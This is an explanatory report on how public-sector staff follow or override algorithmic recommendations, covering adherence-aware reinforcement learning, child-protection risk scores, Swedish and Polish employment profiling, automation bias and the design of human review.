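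Some programs estimate adherence while they learn which actions work. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, adapt *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action in each state. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The adapted version moves it towards

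r + γ [θ × Q(s′, best action) + (1 − θ) × Q(s′, habit)]

where θ is the share of recommendations that staff have followed so far. For the settlement at 80 percent adherence, the target is 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0), or 0.9, the same value as in the calculation above. The program can reach it without anyone having told it the adherence level or the effects of each action.

Faros and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that the estimates converge on the right values. They assume that adherence stays constant, that staff have one fixed, known habit in each situation, and that the program keeps exploring every action in every state.

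Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let adherence differ by state and by action. One of their programs is given how staff usually behave and what each action does, but not which advice staff will accept. It first computes the best advice on the assumption that they will accept everything. It then lowers its adherence estimates where staff refuse, keeping each estimate at the top of the range that the data allow. These optimistic estimates make it test potentially valuable advice before ruling it out. The optimism is safe because higher adherence can never reduce the value of the best advice, so the program's forecast is an upper limit on what it could achieve.

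These programs also need information, supplied or learned, about what people do after refusing. A driver who ignores advice to slow down might keep the same speed or accelerate, and that difference matters more than the refusal. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does not assume a particular response. It uses old records of what people did after each recommendation to estimate the average loss that followed from giving it. If it is known that, say, no more than one person in five refuses, the program can discard some recommendations before using any records, because they would do worse than another recommendation even if every refusal turned out well.

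Ma and colleagues' method adds random errors to the records, so that the program learns about the group but little about any one person's choice. This could matter in an office where the log of overrides also records each employee's conduct. The errors increase the amount of data the program needs. The method handles one decision in one fixed situation, so it does not yet solve the tax office's problem of successive steps, and its test used simulated drivers.

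### When to withhold advice

A recommendation takes time to read, and one that staff will refuse, or that matches what they were going to do, achieves little. Chen and colleagues therefore give the program another option, to *defer*, which means showing no recommendation and letting staff follow their habit. They subtract a cost β from the reward whenever the program gives advice:

reward with advice = ordinary reward − β

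The program then advises only when giving the advice and continuing with the best recommendations is worth at least β more than leaving staff alone until the case ends. An office could set β to the cost of the time a clerk takes to read a recommendation. If reading one takes five minutes and a clerk's time costs $36 an hour, β is $3. Managers who struggle to name a price can instead set a limit, such as two recommendations per case on average, and the program will make recommendations where they help most.

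Chen and colleagues tried this in a simple video game with two kinds of simulated player. One chased stars and ignored walls, while the other avoided walls and ignored stars. The program mostly left the star-chaser alone in the open stretch at the start and gave advice once walls appeared. It did the reverse for the wall-avoider, mostly leaving it alone in the stretch full of walls. The researchers programmed both players to follow 90 percent of the advice, or 70 percent when it told them to climb steeply.

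*Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a working paper by McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, offers a way to find the points where advice is needed. It uses separate models of how staff respond to recommendations and how actions affect the case, so an agency can change its advice without relearning how debtors respond to levies. The total shortfall from the best policy is then the sum of the shortfalls at each step, so the agency can see which steps lose it money.

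For each situation, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri calculate the *potential*, which is how much staff lose by making their usual choice, and the *efficiency*, which is the share of that loss that the advice recovers. If clerks lose $60 at some point in a case and the advice recovers $15, the potential is $60 and the efficiency is 25 percent. They call a situation with high potential and low efficiency a "pitfall". An agency could explain its recommendation better there, or change an earlier recommendation so that fewer cases reach that point. Where potential is low, the agency can leave staff to make their usual choice.

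Their theory is less reliable on when to recommend a second-best action. It values each recommendation as if everyone would follow the best policy afterwards, and in the tax office that assumption leads it to recommend the settlement that clerks then cancel. Their theorem also assumes that staff are more likely to accept an action the closer it is to the best one. If that were true, the best action would also be the most likely to be accepted, and there would be no trade-off. The levy example has a trade-off only because clerks dislike the better action.

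Withholding advice also carries a risk, because clerks who get used to warnings may assume that no warning means the policy has checked the case and found nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that staff who see no recommendation always follow the same habit. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's model instead lets past advice change what staff do on their own.

### Tips instead of recommendations

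An agency can also use a learned policy to teach staff, by giving them one simple rule drawn from the policy to apply themselves instead of proposing an action for each case. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, call such a rule a tip. In their hospital example, experienced doctors have learned to order laboratory tests as early as possible. This simple rule takes time to discover because many other things also affect how long a patient waits.

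The method first trains a policy that performs well but is hard to read. It then compares this policy with records of what people did, and searches through short if-then rules for the one that would most improve people's long-run results if they adopted it. Searching for the rule that best copies the policy would produce a different one, since many differences between what people do and what the policy would do hardly affect results. For a tax office, the rule might be "if a debtor has ignored two calls, file the warrant".

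The researchers tested tips on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant managed a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to three virtual workers to finish a set of orders as quickly as possible. The workers had different strengths, so leaving one idle briefly was sometimes better than giving that worker an unsuitable task. The game involved no chance, but it was difficult to see how an assignment would affect later ones.

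In the normal version, participants played the same kitchen three times. In the disrupted version, they played it twice, then lost their chef and played four more rounds without one. This was the harder test because players had to abandon a strategy they had just learned. The researchers randomly gave participants the algorithm's tip, a tip based on other players' suggestions, a tip from simple statistics about past games, or no tip.

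Participants who saw the algorithm's tip improved substantially more than those who saw no tip or one of the alternatives. As they gained experience, they also changed other parts of their play in ways that the tip did not mention but that fitted the best strategy. These changes matter because a tip can fail in the same way as the settlement scheme. A player who follows it perfectly may still do worse overall by handling the next steps badly. Bastani and colleagues limited their search to simple rules partly to make this less likely.

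The experiment is good evidence that people can learn from a policy in a task with a clear goal and quick feedback. Caseworkers often have neither, and their decisions can depend on personal circumstances, such as a debtor's illness, that have no equivalent in the kitchen task. Tips leave more of the decision to staff than a recommendation does, since the clerk still has to judge whether a tip suits the case.

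People may learn less from advice that is easier to follow. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri reanalysed experiments in which 490 people played seven rounds of a game about charging an electric car on a long drive. Some players got precise advice, such as stopping to charge 45 percent, while others got broad advice, such as charging enough for the current stretch and the next. The table shows how often players chose an action within five minutes of the best one.

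| | Precise advice | Broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| While they received advice | 82% | 51% |
| Afterwards, on a familiar route | 52% | 68% |
| Afterwards, with new traffic conditions | 47% | 61% |

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call these figures compliance, but the figures measure good choices, including those made in rounds without advice. The pattern suggests that precise recommendations leave people less able to manage alone, which would be a problem for an agency that relies on staff to take over if it withdraws the policy. The working paper's time figures are less trustworthy. In one place it puts the typical loss with precise advice at 18 minutes a round. In another it gives an average gap of 223 minutes, the same gap it reports for players before they had any advice.

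### What a single adherence level hides

The tax office's return is 0.38 if every clerk follows each recommendation with the same probability and decides independently each time. If instead 80 percent of clerks always follow the policy, 20 percent never do, and each clerk keeps a case from start to finish, adherence is still 80 percent, but no case gets a mix of the two procedures. The average return is then 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.54, nearly as good as full adherence.

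If these clerks instead hand each case to a randomly chosen colleague after the first step, the return falls back to 0.38. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open what the best advice is when random differences in adherence persist over time, as they probably do in most offices with settled staff. An agency might gain more by changing who handles the second step than by changing its recommendations.

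The model also leaves out why staff refuse. Suppose clerks refuse a settlement for one business in five because they know from a phone call that it would fail, and handle every other step correctly. The return is again about 0.54, but the program uses only the 80 percent adherence rate and calculates that the office should stop recommending settlements. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say that their model reproduces how often people depart from advice but does not explain why. They also assume that the program has the right model of the case, and McLaughlin and Sinchaisri assume that staff have no relevant information the program lacks. The result that higher adherence is always better depends on such assumptions, so an agency that keeps staff in the decision because they know things the policy doesn't account for should not rely on it.

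Adjusting recommendations to past refusals can also preserve a bias. If clerks in one district rarely accept recommendations to cancel a penalty, the program will learn that recommending cancellations there achieves little, and may stop. Debtors in that district would then lose even the few cancellations that clerks used to accept. An agency can guard against this by comparing the actions the policy rates highest with those it recommends in each district.

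Adherence also changes over time. Staff may trust a system more after a run of good results or less after one bad mistake, and the advice itself affects these changes in trust. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubt that a program could solve for these reactions in a process with many steps, and suggest re-estimating θ as new records come in. Those records can show that clerks in one office have begun to refuse more often, but somebody has to look at the refused cases to find out whether the clerks have become careless or the policy has become worse.

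## What staff do with recommendations

Researchers have studied how public staff respond to algorithmic advice mainly in child protection and employment services. Most of the systems are risk scores. Sweden's employment service also turns a prediction into a recommended action, and Poland's used a simple points formula. None of these systems learned from rewards which action works best, as a reinforcement-learning system does, but their users also had to choose whether to follow the advice.

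### A score that appeared only in the morning

In the United States, teachers, doctors and others report suspected child abuse to a hotline, and the local agency decides which reports to pursue. In one large county in the West, teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers make most of these decisions. Each team gets an hour for as many as four reports. They can close a report, order an informal assessment of the family, or open a formal investigation. If an investigation confirms the abuse, the person responsible usually goes on a state register, which can bar them from certain jobs.

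In December 2021, the county gave its teams a risk score from a model that predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. The model uses 460 facts, and most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection. The team sees a number from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red, and a label from "very low" to "very high". The model does not use the new report, so the team always has important information that the score leaves out.

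The county's software could display the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this technical limit to estimate how the score affected decisions. Comparing morning and afternoon teams would isolate the score's effect if both handled similar reports, but the reports differed somewhat because schools, hospitals and police tend to call at different times of day.

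A *difference-in-differences* comparison can deal with lasting differences of this kind by subtracting the gap between mornings and afternoons before the score arrived from the gap afterward. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their design as difference-in-differences, but report that unreliable timestamps kept them from separating mornings from afternoons before the launch. Their estimates therefore depend on adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the details of the report. They began with about 130,000 records, each linking one child to one report, but their main estimates use between 6,845 and 22,804 of them.

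The table combines the coefficients from their most fully adjusted models. It shows the percentage-point change in the share of reports that teams pursued with an assessment or investigation.

| Risk label | When the score was available | When the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

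Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced the pursuit of low-risk reports and had no effect on high-risk ones. The right-hand column roughly fits this, but teams chose when to consult the score and may have done so in unusual cases. The left-hand column avoids that problem and shows smaller reductions for children labelled "low" and "medium", and an increase for those labelled "high". The unadjusted figures after the launch point in the opposite direction, with morning teams pursuing 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

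Teams did not rank children by score. In both sets of estimates, they pursued reports about children scored "very high" less often than reports about those scored "very low", by about 1 to 12 percentage points, whether or not they had the score.

The evidence on formal investigations is weaker still. Haim and Vaithianathan report that using the score moved lower-risk cases towards the informal track. When teams used the score, the rate of formal investigation for children labelled "low" fell by an estimated 16 percentage points before any adjustment, but by only about 1 point after all adjustments. Children labelled "very low" became about 6 points more likely to face a formal investigation.

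According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, although teams recorded using the score more and more often. They suggest that staff may have learned what they could from the score, or learned to disregard it, or that the score itself became less accurate. If staff had learned from the score, they would have applied that knowledge in afternoon sessions too, and the gap between sessions would have shrunk even though the score had a lasting effect.

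Haim and Vaithianathan used the colours to test whether a label works like a recommendation. A child with a model output of 0.54 is almost the same as one with 0.56, but the screen shows the first as medium risk in yellow and the second as high risk in orange. They compared children just above and just below each of the four boundaries. Crossing from orange to red made both pursuit and formal investigation more likely. Crossing from "very low" to "low" made pursuit less likely, even though the label indicated higher risk. The other two boundaries had no clear effect. The county had never told teams what to do at each colour, so an explicit recommendation might have had more influence.

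Haim and Vaithianathan think advice may change very little if staff are free to ignore it, so an agency that wants it to change decisions may have to back it with a rule. They suggest that the county could pursue every high-risk report unless the team gives reasons not to. In support, they note that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. That comparison favours the score somewhat, because the model only had to predict removals, while the teams had to apply a legal test to the new report.

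### A trial in Colorado

Advice can also improve decisions without making staff follow it more often. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county of a similar risk score built by Vaithianathan and colleagues. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five people discussed reports on 4,681 children. They could look up the score only for randomly chosen households. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

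Teams first heard the full report read aloud, then looked up the score and talked until everyone agreed. They didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

The county had trained staff not to rely on the score alone, using examples in which the score would be misleading. State law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has a low score because of having no history with the agency. Another child may have a high score because of a long history, but the agency should not investigate if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them.

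Teams with the score investigated about as many children as teams without it, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Measuring only whether staff followed the score would therefore have shown no effect. But children whose teams had the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068), and their index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial, but not the method of combining them. The number of new reports about the same children was not significantly lower. The evidence of a benefit is fairly good, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

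Teams chose different children to investigate when they had access to the score. Investigators then found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when the team did not have the score. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards, which suggests that teams had become better at recognizing families they could leave alone.

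Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new report. With the score, the notes more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new" and "prior" that contrast the present report with the past, though both increases were only about 4 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came in difficult cases, such as when the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills could not rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded teams to discuss the family's history.

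High scores did not lead to more investigations, partly because many of the children who received them already had open cases or had recently been through an investigation. Another visit might have added little. The model predicted how much danger a child was in, but the teams also had to judge whether an investigation would help.

If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how often teams investigated children at each score, they would have concluded that staff ignored the tool. This makes the dilemma Haim and Vaithianathan describe less convincing, because they judged the score's influence mainly by investigation rates at each level of risk. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring teams to investigate high-scoring children would probably have produced worse results than letting the teams use the score as they saw fit.

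A recommendation from a learned policy may be harder to use in this way. A team can discuss a score that summarizes a family's history, but a tax clerk learns nothing about the debtor from "file a warrant." The clerk would need to see the main facts behind the recommendation to get a similar benefit.

### Race in child-protection decisions

In the Colorado trial, teams without the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with similarly low scores. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have led staff to compare these children with others at low risk and to rely less on stereotypes. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

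Elsewhere, staff have corrected the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the Pennsylvania risk score for child abuse and neglect. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarizes their finding that decisions based on the tool's predictions would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the predictions.

Haim and Vaithianathan describe a study of the same tool by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that racial disparities in screening and in removals from home fell after the county introduced it. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff who did not have it, whereas Cheng and colleagues, who found that staff corrected the tool, compared staff using it with the tool alone. Both findings can be right if disparities are smallest when staff and the tool work together.

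Overrides can also widen a disparity if staff reject advice more readily for one group than another. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, looked for this pattern in child welfare. They did not find that staff's willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would have compounded earlier injustices.

### Swedish caseworkers and American judges

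Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to predict how likely a jobseeker is to find work and recommend an action to a caseworker. It recommends a programme, such as coaching or vocational training, for jobseekers at the highest risk of long-term unemployment, and independent job search for the rest. The caseworker then meets the jobseeker remotely and decides. The system is not a learned policy, because it does not estimate whom a programme would help.

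Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used records from 2022 to compare the results of caseworkers' decisions with what would have happened if they had accepted every recommendation. Jobseekers book a time slot and cannot choose a caseworker, so whom they meet is close to random. Caseworkers who assign many people to programmes therefore see much the same mix of jobseekers as those who assign few. Rambjer used these differences in assignment rates to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had decided differently.

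If programmes go to the people who need them most, those left to search alone should be people who would find work anyway. The employment rate among people searching alone was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's recommendations. Only one caseworker in five did better than the algorithm on this measure. Jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often were also less likely to find work.

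Poor forecasting does not seem to be the whole explanation. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they overrode a recommendation for a specific programme. Some wrote that the jobseeker had a good chance of finding work, and these jobseekers did find work more often than a random selection would have. Caseworkers could therefore recognize good prospects to some extent, and many of their other overrides probably had a different purpose.

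One of the caseworkers' aims may have been to balance the treatment of immigrants and Swedish-born people. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers reduced this imbalance by assigning more Swedish-born people. As a result, employment fell among Swedish-born people and stayed the same among immigrants.

The studies described earlier of bail judges who use risk scores also found that discretion often reduces accuracy and can widen racial disparities. Using a method from one of those studies, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, Rambjer found that 80 percent of caseworkers did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90 percent of judges in that study. Rambjer points out that a forecast comes closer to settling a bail decision than a job-programme decision, because detention prevents the most misconduct among the defendants most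 likely to commit it. A caseworker can accept the forecast and still have a good reason to refuse the recommendation, since the person with the worst prospects may not gain the most from a programme. Swedish caseworkers therefore had more room than judges to improve on the algorithm, but on average they did not. Randomized evidence from courts is scarce, and Grimon and Mills note that a trial by Imai and colleagues evaluated only one judge.

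### Poland's 0.58 percent

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The system added up points for the answers to 24 questions rather than calculating a statistical risk score. Officials had set the cut-offs to produce roughly the share of people they wanted in each profile. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the computer's result.

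Counsellors hardly ever altered profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites a ministry count in which staff had altered 0.58 percent of them. Nearly half of the counsellors had done so at least once. The average caseload was 234 people, so a typical counsellor would have changed one or two profiles. In later figures, the rate was still below 4 percent.

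Counsellors could accept the result with no extra work, but had to justify any change in writing. The software also warned them that it recorded every change, and the ministry could check their reasons. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the 16 answers the counsellor had to enter. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day.

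Staff could accept the results without trusting them. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Some worked around it instead. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when a client's main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" when it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

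Counsellors could also influence the result without meaning to. They sometimes skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer. The ministry advised counsellors not to show jobseekers the possible answers, so jobseekers could not correct them.

HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes three ways staff used the system. Many let the computer decide, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker expected. The override rate shows little of this variation. For example, if a counsellor chooses answers that lead to the desired profile and then accepts it, the log shows that the counsellor and the computer agreed.

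Workarounds like these could do more damage in a learned policy. If clerks enter false answers to get the recommendation they want, the next round of training will use those answers as if they were true. An agency can look for the problem by recording every answer that staff change after seeing a recommendation.

### Why staff follow or refuse

Override rates vary widely. Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred by the ministry's early count, while merchants at the car-parts retailer described earlier rejected 71 percent of their tool's recommendations. Rambjer also mentions a randomized pilot in which caseworkers followed a targeting tool so little that it had no measurable effect on employment. Research on why people rely too much on algorithms has focused on the limits of human thinking. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues that policy,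 organization, professional standards and technology also shape how staff oversee an algorithm.

A heavy **workload** can lead staff to accept or reject a recommendation, depending on which is easier. In Poland, refusing the result took more work than accepting it. In Google's data centres, operators complained that carrying out the recommendations was tiring. A busy tax clerk may accept a recommendation to close a case but resist one that requires a field visit. If staff follow recommendations for some actions much more often than for others, the agency should check how long each action takes before drawing conclusions about trust.

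Requiring staff to explain an override makes it more work to reject a recommendation, but the effect depends on the setting. Swedish caseworkers also had to record a reason, and they still departed from the algorithm often enough to affect employment. The rule that Haim and Vaithianathan suggest for high-risk children would add similar work. The teams applying it would have a better chance of overriding recommendations anyway than the Polish counsellors did, because several people discuss each report, usually for up to 15 minutes.

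Fear of blame can also affect what staff do. When a Polish counsellor changed a profile, the change was recorded under their name for the ministry to inspect. A counsellor who accepted a bad profile could blame the ministry's formula. In child protection, the greatest fear is closing a report on a child who later dies. Haim and Vaithianathan expect this fear to make agencies investigate too much, and a high score in the file could add to the pressure. Yet the Colorado teams did not investigate more children when they could see the scores. They faced no professional penalty for disregarding the tool, and they made each decision unanimously, so no one bore the responsibility alone.

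With a learned policy, different people may get the blame and the credit. A clerk who follows a recommendation to file an early warrant has to deal with an angry debtor right away. Any money the warrant brings in comes months later, when a colleague carries out the levy.

Having information that the algorithm lacks is the best reason to reject its recommendation, but it does not guarantee a better decision. Colorado child-protection teams knew what the new report said, and Swedish caseworkers had met the jobseeker, but only the Colorado teams clearly improved on what the algorithm could do alone. Grimon and Mills think it helped that those teams knew what went into the score and discussed each case as a group. The teams could also name exactly what the score left out, and they knew that it mattered under the law. Swedish caseworkers, by contrast, had to decide how much weight to give a single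 conversation.

Staff who do not understand a prediction will find it hard to tell whether they know something it leaves out. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers, then carried out interviews and observation at job centres. Caseworkers there struggled to understand an algorithm's prediction of long-term unemployment and were unsure what use it was.

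Staff also have reason to follow advice when it **agrees with their own judgement**. The Danish caseworkers saw value in AI that would strengthen their argument when they asked managers for extra resources or assigned someone to a programme. A caseworker who uses predictions this way may cite only the ones that help. But the results for low-scoring Black children in Colorado suggest that staff do not use advice only to confirm what they already think. The effect of advice on decisions is difficult to measure in the field because staff seldom write down what they intended to do before they saw it.

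**Experience with the tool** had different effects in the two child-protection studies. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score's influence faded. Grimon and Mills split the children in their study into four equal groups by the date of the first report. The reduction in harm was similar in the first three groups but disappeared in the last, probably because too little time was left to observe hospital visits. The estimates for each group are imprecise, so some fading could have gone unnoticed. At the end of the trial, supervisors could still explain correctly that the score summarized a family's history and did not cover every kind of future risk.

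Early experience with a learned policy could mislead staff if its rewards arrive late. A tax clerk who tries a good policy for a month may stop following it before the warrants it recommends have led to any levies. A policy that collects quick payments but later drives debtors into default would look better at first.

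## Why staff miss wrong recommendations, and how to design the review

Suppose a learned policy recommends a levy on a debtor's bank account, but the file contains a hospital letter that makes the levy a mistake. One clerk shows automation complacency by approving the levy without opening the letter, because the last 50 recommendations were fine. Another reads the letter but assumes the recommendation must already reflect it, which is automation bias.

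The two failures need different remedies. A smaller caseload may get a clerk to open the letter, but it does little for a clerk who has already read it. An agency can partly tell the failures apart by checking its logs to see whether staff opened the relevant document before accepting a wrong recommendation. Researchers often call both failures "automation bias". *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating tasks to AI agents, defines the term as substituting an automated recommendation for vigilant reasoning, which covers both.

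### How attention and judgement fail

Staff grow more complacent when errors are rare. If checking a recommendation takes five minutes, a clerk finds an error about every 50 minutes when one in ten is wrong, but it takes more than eight hours to find one when one in a hundred is wrong. A clerk who stops checking will usually see no bad result for days.

A better policy can lead to more wrong actions if staff check its recommendations less carefully. As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and staff catch 80 percent of those, so 20 wrong actions per thousand recommendations take effect. If retraining cuts the error rate to 4 percent but staff relax and catch only 30 percent of the errors, 28 per thousand take effect. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. *Confirmation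 bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that they knew to be usually correct, and concludes that giving them useful help is not simple.

A heavy workload makes both failures more likely. A hurried clerk opens fewer documents and has less time to work out what each one means for the case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance.

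Seeing the recommendation first mainly affects judgement. A clerk who opens a file with no advice has to ask what to do about this debtor, while one who has just read "levy" is more likely to ask the narrower question of whether anything rules a levy out. Psychologists call the pull of an initial suggestion *anchoring*. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that it gets stronger when people have little time.

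Staff can also miss an error because the system proposes nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both kinds of mistake in aviation and monitoring, where people act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A learned policy can easily cause the second kind, because "no action" is one of its options. If clerks see only the cases in which the policy proposes a warrant or a levy, nobody will notice the debtor who should have got a payment plan, so the review queue should also include some "no action" cases.

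### Do officials simply defer?

Many of the experiments that found automation bias tested people with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Studies that did find it among such experts found a much weaker effect.

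However, expertise does not fully protect reviewers against wrong recommendations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

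*‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested 124 serving Dutch police officers with recommended actions instead of scores. Each officer was given up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to choose one of two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. Interviews with other officers had shown which place most police would pick by instinct. For the robbery, it was the one near the highway, since robbers usually flee by fast car. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation matched the instinctive choice and whether it came with a reason. The table shows the officers' average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

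| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advice went against officers' instinct | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their instincts (p = 0.003), and those who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it (p = 0.045). The reasons given for the advice had no significant effect. This looks like confirmation bias, the habit of accepting what fits one's existing view, rather than blind deference. But neither location was objectively correct, so the experiment cannot show whether officers who relied on their instincts would have rejected bad advice or good advice.

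Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both automatic deference and selective following. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. They found the same in a second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

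Those two experiments tested members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automatic deference, but they also found no selective following. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal in the Netherlands over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert. So selective following is a real risk, but public staff do not always do it.

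### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County produced many real errors, which are better evidence than invented ones. The county gave its hotline workers the screening tool in August 2016 and later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some facts about families. Some scores were also off because information about the adults in a case had changed. Most of the errors were small.

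*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw with the scores the model gives on recalculated data. Workers did not treat children with the same displayed score alike, as they would have if they had followed the screen blindly. Among children with displayed scores between 11 and 15 out of 20, workers referred for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose displayed score was too low, and only about 30 percent of the others. The findings supported these choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated children whose displayed score was too low and for 15 percent of the other investigated children.

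Workers did less well with scores that were too high, treating them much like correct ones except at the top of the scale. The tool labelled some reports in that range "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. Workers sent 66 percent of all reports with this label for investigation, and 57 percent of those that had it only because of the fault.

They overrode 43 percent of the wrong labels, but they also overrode 34 percent of all mandatory labels, so much of the 43 percent probably reflects a general readiness to override rather than detection of the fault. Most of the wrongly labelled reports still led to an investigation, although some may have warranted one because of what the caller said.

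Workers could have produced these results without noticing that any score was wrong, simply by listening to the call, reading the family's records and giving the score modest weight. That is encouraging for an agency, because it is easier to supply staff with independent evidence than to keep them suspicious of a system that is usually right.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests two reasons the workers had such evidence. They could still open the original records, which held the correct family history even when the score did not reflect it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. New staff who have always had a recommendation may lack this skill. An agency could train them on cases with the recommendation hidden and give experienced staff some of these cases too.

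The Allegheny finding fits with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's. In both studies, people combined the algorithm's output with what they already believed rather than simply deferring to it. In Allegheny County, those beliefs came from the call and the records, so when staff disagreed with the algorithm, it had often made a real error. In the teacher experiment, some of the beliefs came from a stereotype, and participants resisted a prediction less when it matched that stereotype.

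Staff are therefore least likely to catch the errors they would have made themselves. This is a problem when a policy is trained on the agency's own records. If an audit policy has learned from auditors to overlook some kind of hidden income, those same auditors will find its recommendations sensible. Someone from outside the office has to look for these errors.

### Before or after the recommendation

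An agency can require staff to record their own decision before they see the policy's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which this reduced overreliance. Participants preferred and trusted the designs without this step, so an agency should not choose a design by asking staff which they prefer.

Deciding first has another drawback. A clerk who has written "phone call" may defend that choice, and the officers in Selten and colleagues' study already placed less trust in advice that contradicted them. The clerk may reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones. In an invented example for weighing this trade-off, 50 of 1,000 recommended levies are wrong.

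| | Wrong levies stopped | Right levies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk sees the recommendation first | 10 of 50 | 20 of 950 |
| Clerk decides first | 25 of 50 | 95 of 950 |

Having staff decide first stops 15 more wrong levies but misses 75 more right ones. Ignoring the extra staff time, this is worthwhile if a wrong levy does more than five times as much harm as a missed one. That is plausible when a levy can cause someone to lose their home and the office can try again next month, but much less plausible for reminder letters.

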